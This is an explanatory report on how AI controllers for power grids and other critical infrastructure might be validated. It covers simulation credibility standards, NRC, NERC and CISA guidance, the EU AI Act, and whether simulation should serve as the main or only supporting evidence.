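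The 2024 edition assesses the model separately from the results of a particular use, which suits controller testing. A grid simulator that has matched many single outages might rate highly as a model, while its results for a cascade of ten line outages rate poorly because the inputs are uncertain. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a vendor's glossary entry, the ratings run from level 0, for insufficient evidence, to level 4. For validation, level 4 means that all of the model's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system across its full operation, so no grid simulator can reach it for blackouts that have never happened.

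A high rating on NASA's scale is not the probability that the model is right. The first edition of the scale assessed the results and the rigour of the process behind them, on the premise that a more rigorous process generally makes results more credible. In a presentation on that edition, NASA (2010) stressed that the scale did not claim to measure credibility itself. ASME's V&V 20 standard does measure a model's error, but only at the conditions tested. It is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

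The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, issued an assessment in October 2024 of how its rules and guidance apply to AI. According to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), the assessment found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. One type of gap is that the tests before a plant starts operating may omit its AI. The assessment recommended new guidance on subjects including systematic testing and documentation to cover rare events, and the design of fail-safes in safety systems.

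These recommendations are not binding. The working group that considered them placed new rulemaking among its less desirable options, along with relying on consensus AI standards, which it said do not readily address the gaps. The NRC describes its existing framework as generally sufficient. It does not regulate AI as a technology, but AI in a reactor is still subject to the binding rules for whatever function it performs. In September 2026 the NRC held a public workshop that covered progress on the regulatory and technical questions.

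Grosvenor and colleagues read the nuclear documents more strongly, claiming in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" an arrangement in which learned models generate proposals and decisions rest on validated physics. They later acknowledge that their sources include a gap assessment, a proposed rule, research literature and a standard still in development, and that these do not form a single certification regime. "Requires" is too strong for most of these documents, though they may well all support this arrangement.

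For power grids, the closest thing to a rule on simulation evidence concerns equipment models. According to Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, a draft NERC guideline from 2026 recommends evaluating equipment as built, running commissioning tests, validating the model after commissioning, and repeating the tests periodically. NERC also released a draft white paper on validating equipment models for comment in August 2026. Guidelines and white papers are advisory, whereas NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. If owners followed the draft guideline, grid simulators would be a better basis for testing a controller, but the guideline does not cover testing the controller itself.

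An industry project may fill some of that gap. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, an EPRI project intended to develop risk scenarios, templates for documenting evidence and an open-source assessment toolkit. Its founding members include NERC and PJM, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products. The voluntary framework will sort uses of AI into tiers, which could allow stricter tests for a controller that acts alone than for one that advises.

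The CISA guidance is voluntary too. It covers machine learning at several levels of an industrial control system, from the local controllers that run a single process up to site-wide supervision. It advises owners to test and evaluate models continuously and to build in oversight and failsafes, but it does not set a failure probability.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for such systems were to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The system must also be robust against errors and faults, and the Act mentions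 backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. People must be able to oversee and override the system.

The Act does not specify the thresholds or how good a simulator has to be. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. It is also unclear which controllers the duties cover. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A controller that switches substations to prevent overloads might qualify, but one that only reduces a cooling plant's energy use might not.

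### Main evidence or supporting evidence?

The first argument for relying mainly on simulation is that no other test can produce hundreds of regional failures, and 82 years of quiet operation is not a practical substitute. Grid operators already rely on simulation for serious decisions, since every N-1 check simulates an outage that hasn't happened. A failure that a full-physics simulation confirms is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can examine it and judge whether the real plant would behave the same way.

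A simulator does not need to be as accurate to compare two controllers as it does to estimate how often either will fail. If a tester runs the learned controller and the conventional one through the same 100,000 scenarios, and the simulator makes every storm slightly too mild, both failure rates will be too low, but the controller with the lower rate will probably still be the more reliable one. However, the learned controller may have trained in that simulator and adapted to its errors, which would give it an unfair advantage over the conventional one. Testing both in a simulator that a different team built and that was not used for training removes much of this advantage.

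One argument for giving simulation only a supporting role is that the third term of the inequality at the start depends on equipment behaviour that nobody has measured, and that behaviour matters most in rare failures. Saman Zonouz, a Georgia Tech researcher who helped plan a National Academies workshop on AI in the electricity system, argues for resilience. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), he describes the goal as a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. The owner of such a grid would not need to trust a simulated probability of 1 in 10,000 for the controller, and would use simulation to find faults and set the limits within which the controller may act.

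Grosvenor and colleagues take a position between these two. They argue that the final decision should rest on validated physics and never on a learned model, which can be confidently wrong in conditions absent from its training data. A neural surrogate could then only choose scenarios and speed up the search, but physics simulation would remain the main evidence. POWER more modestly advises utilities to try AI first on a standalone digital model with no physical connection to the grid, which both sides could accept.

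The supporting role is safer where a fallback has time to act, such as when a line overheats over several minutes. This role still depends on simulation, because takeovers are too rare to test on the plant, but the simulator only has to support a figure of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. A full physics simulator can produce enough runs for that, and engineers can add a generous margin for model error. When voltage collapses within seconds, only automatic protection can respond in time, and it may be unable to save the grid. The owner then has to keep the controller away from states where a collapse can start, and rely largely on simulation to identify them.
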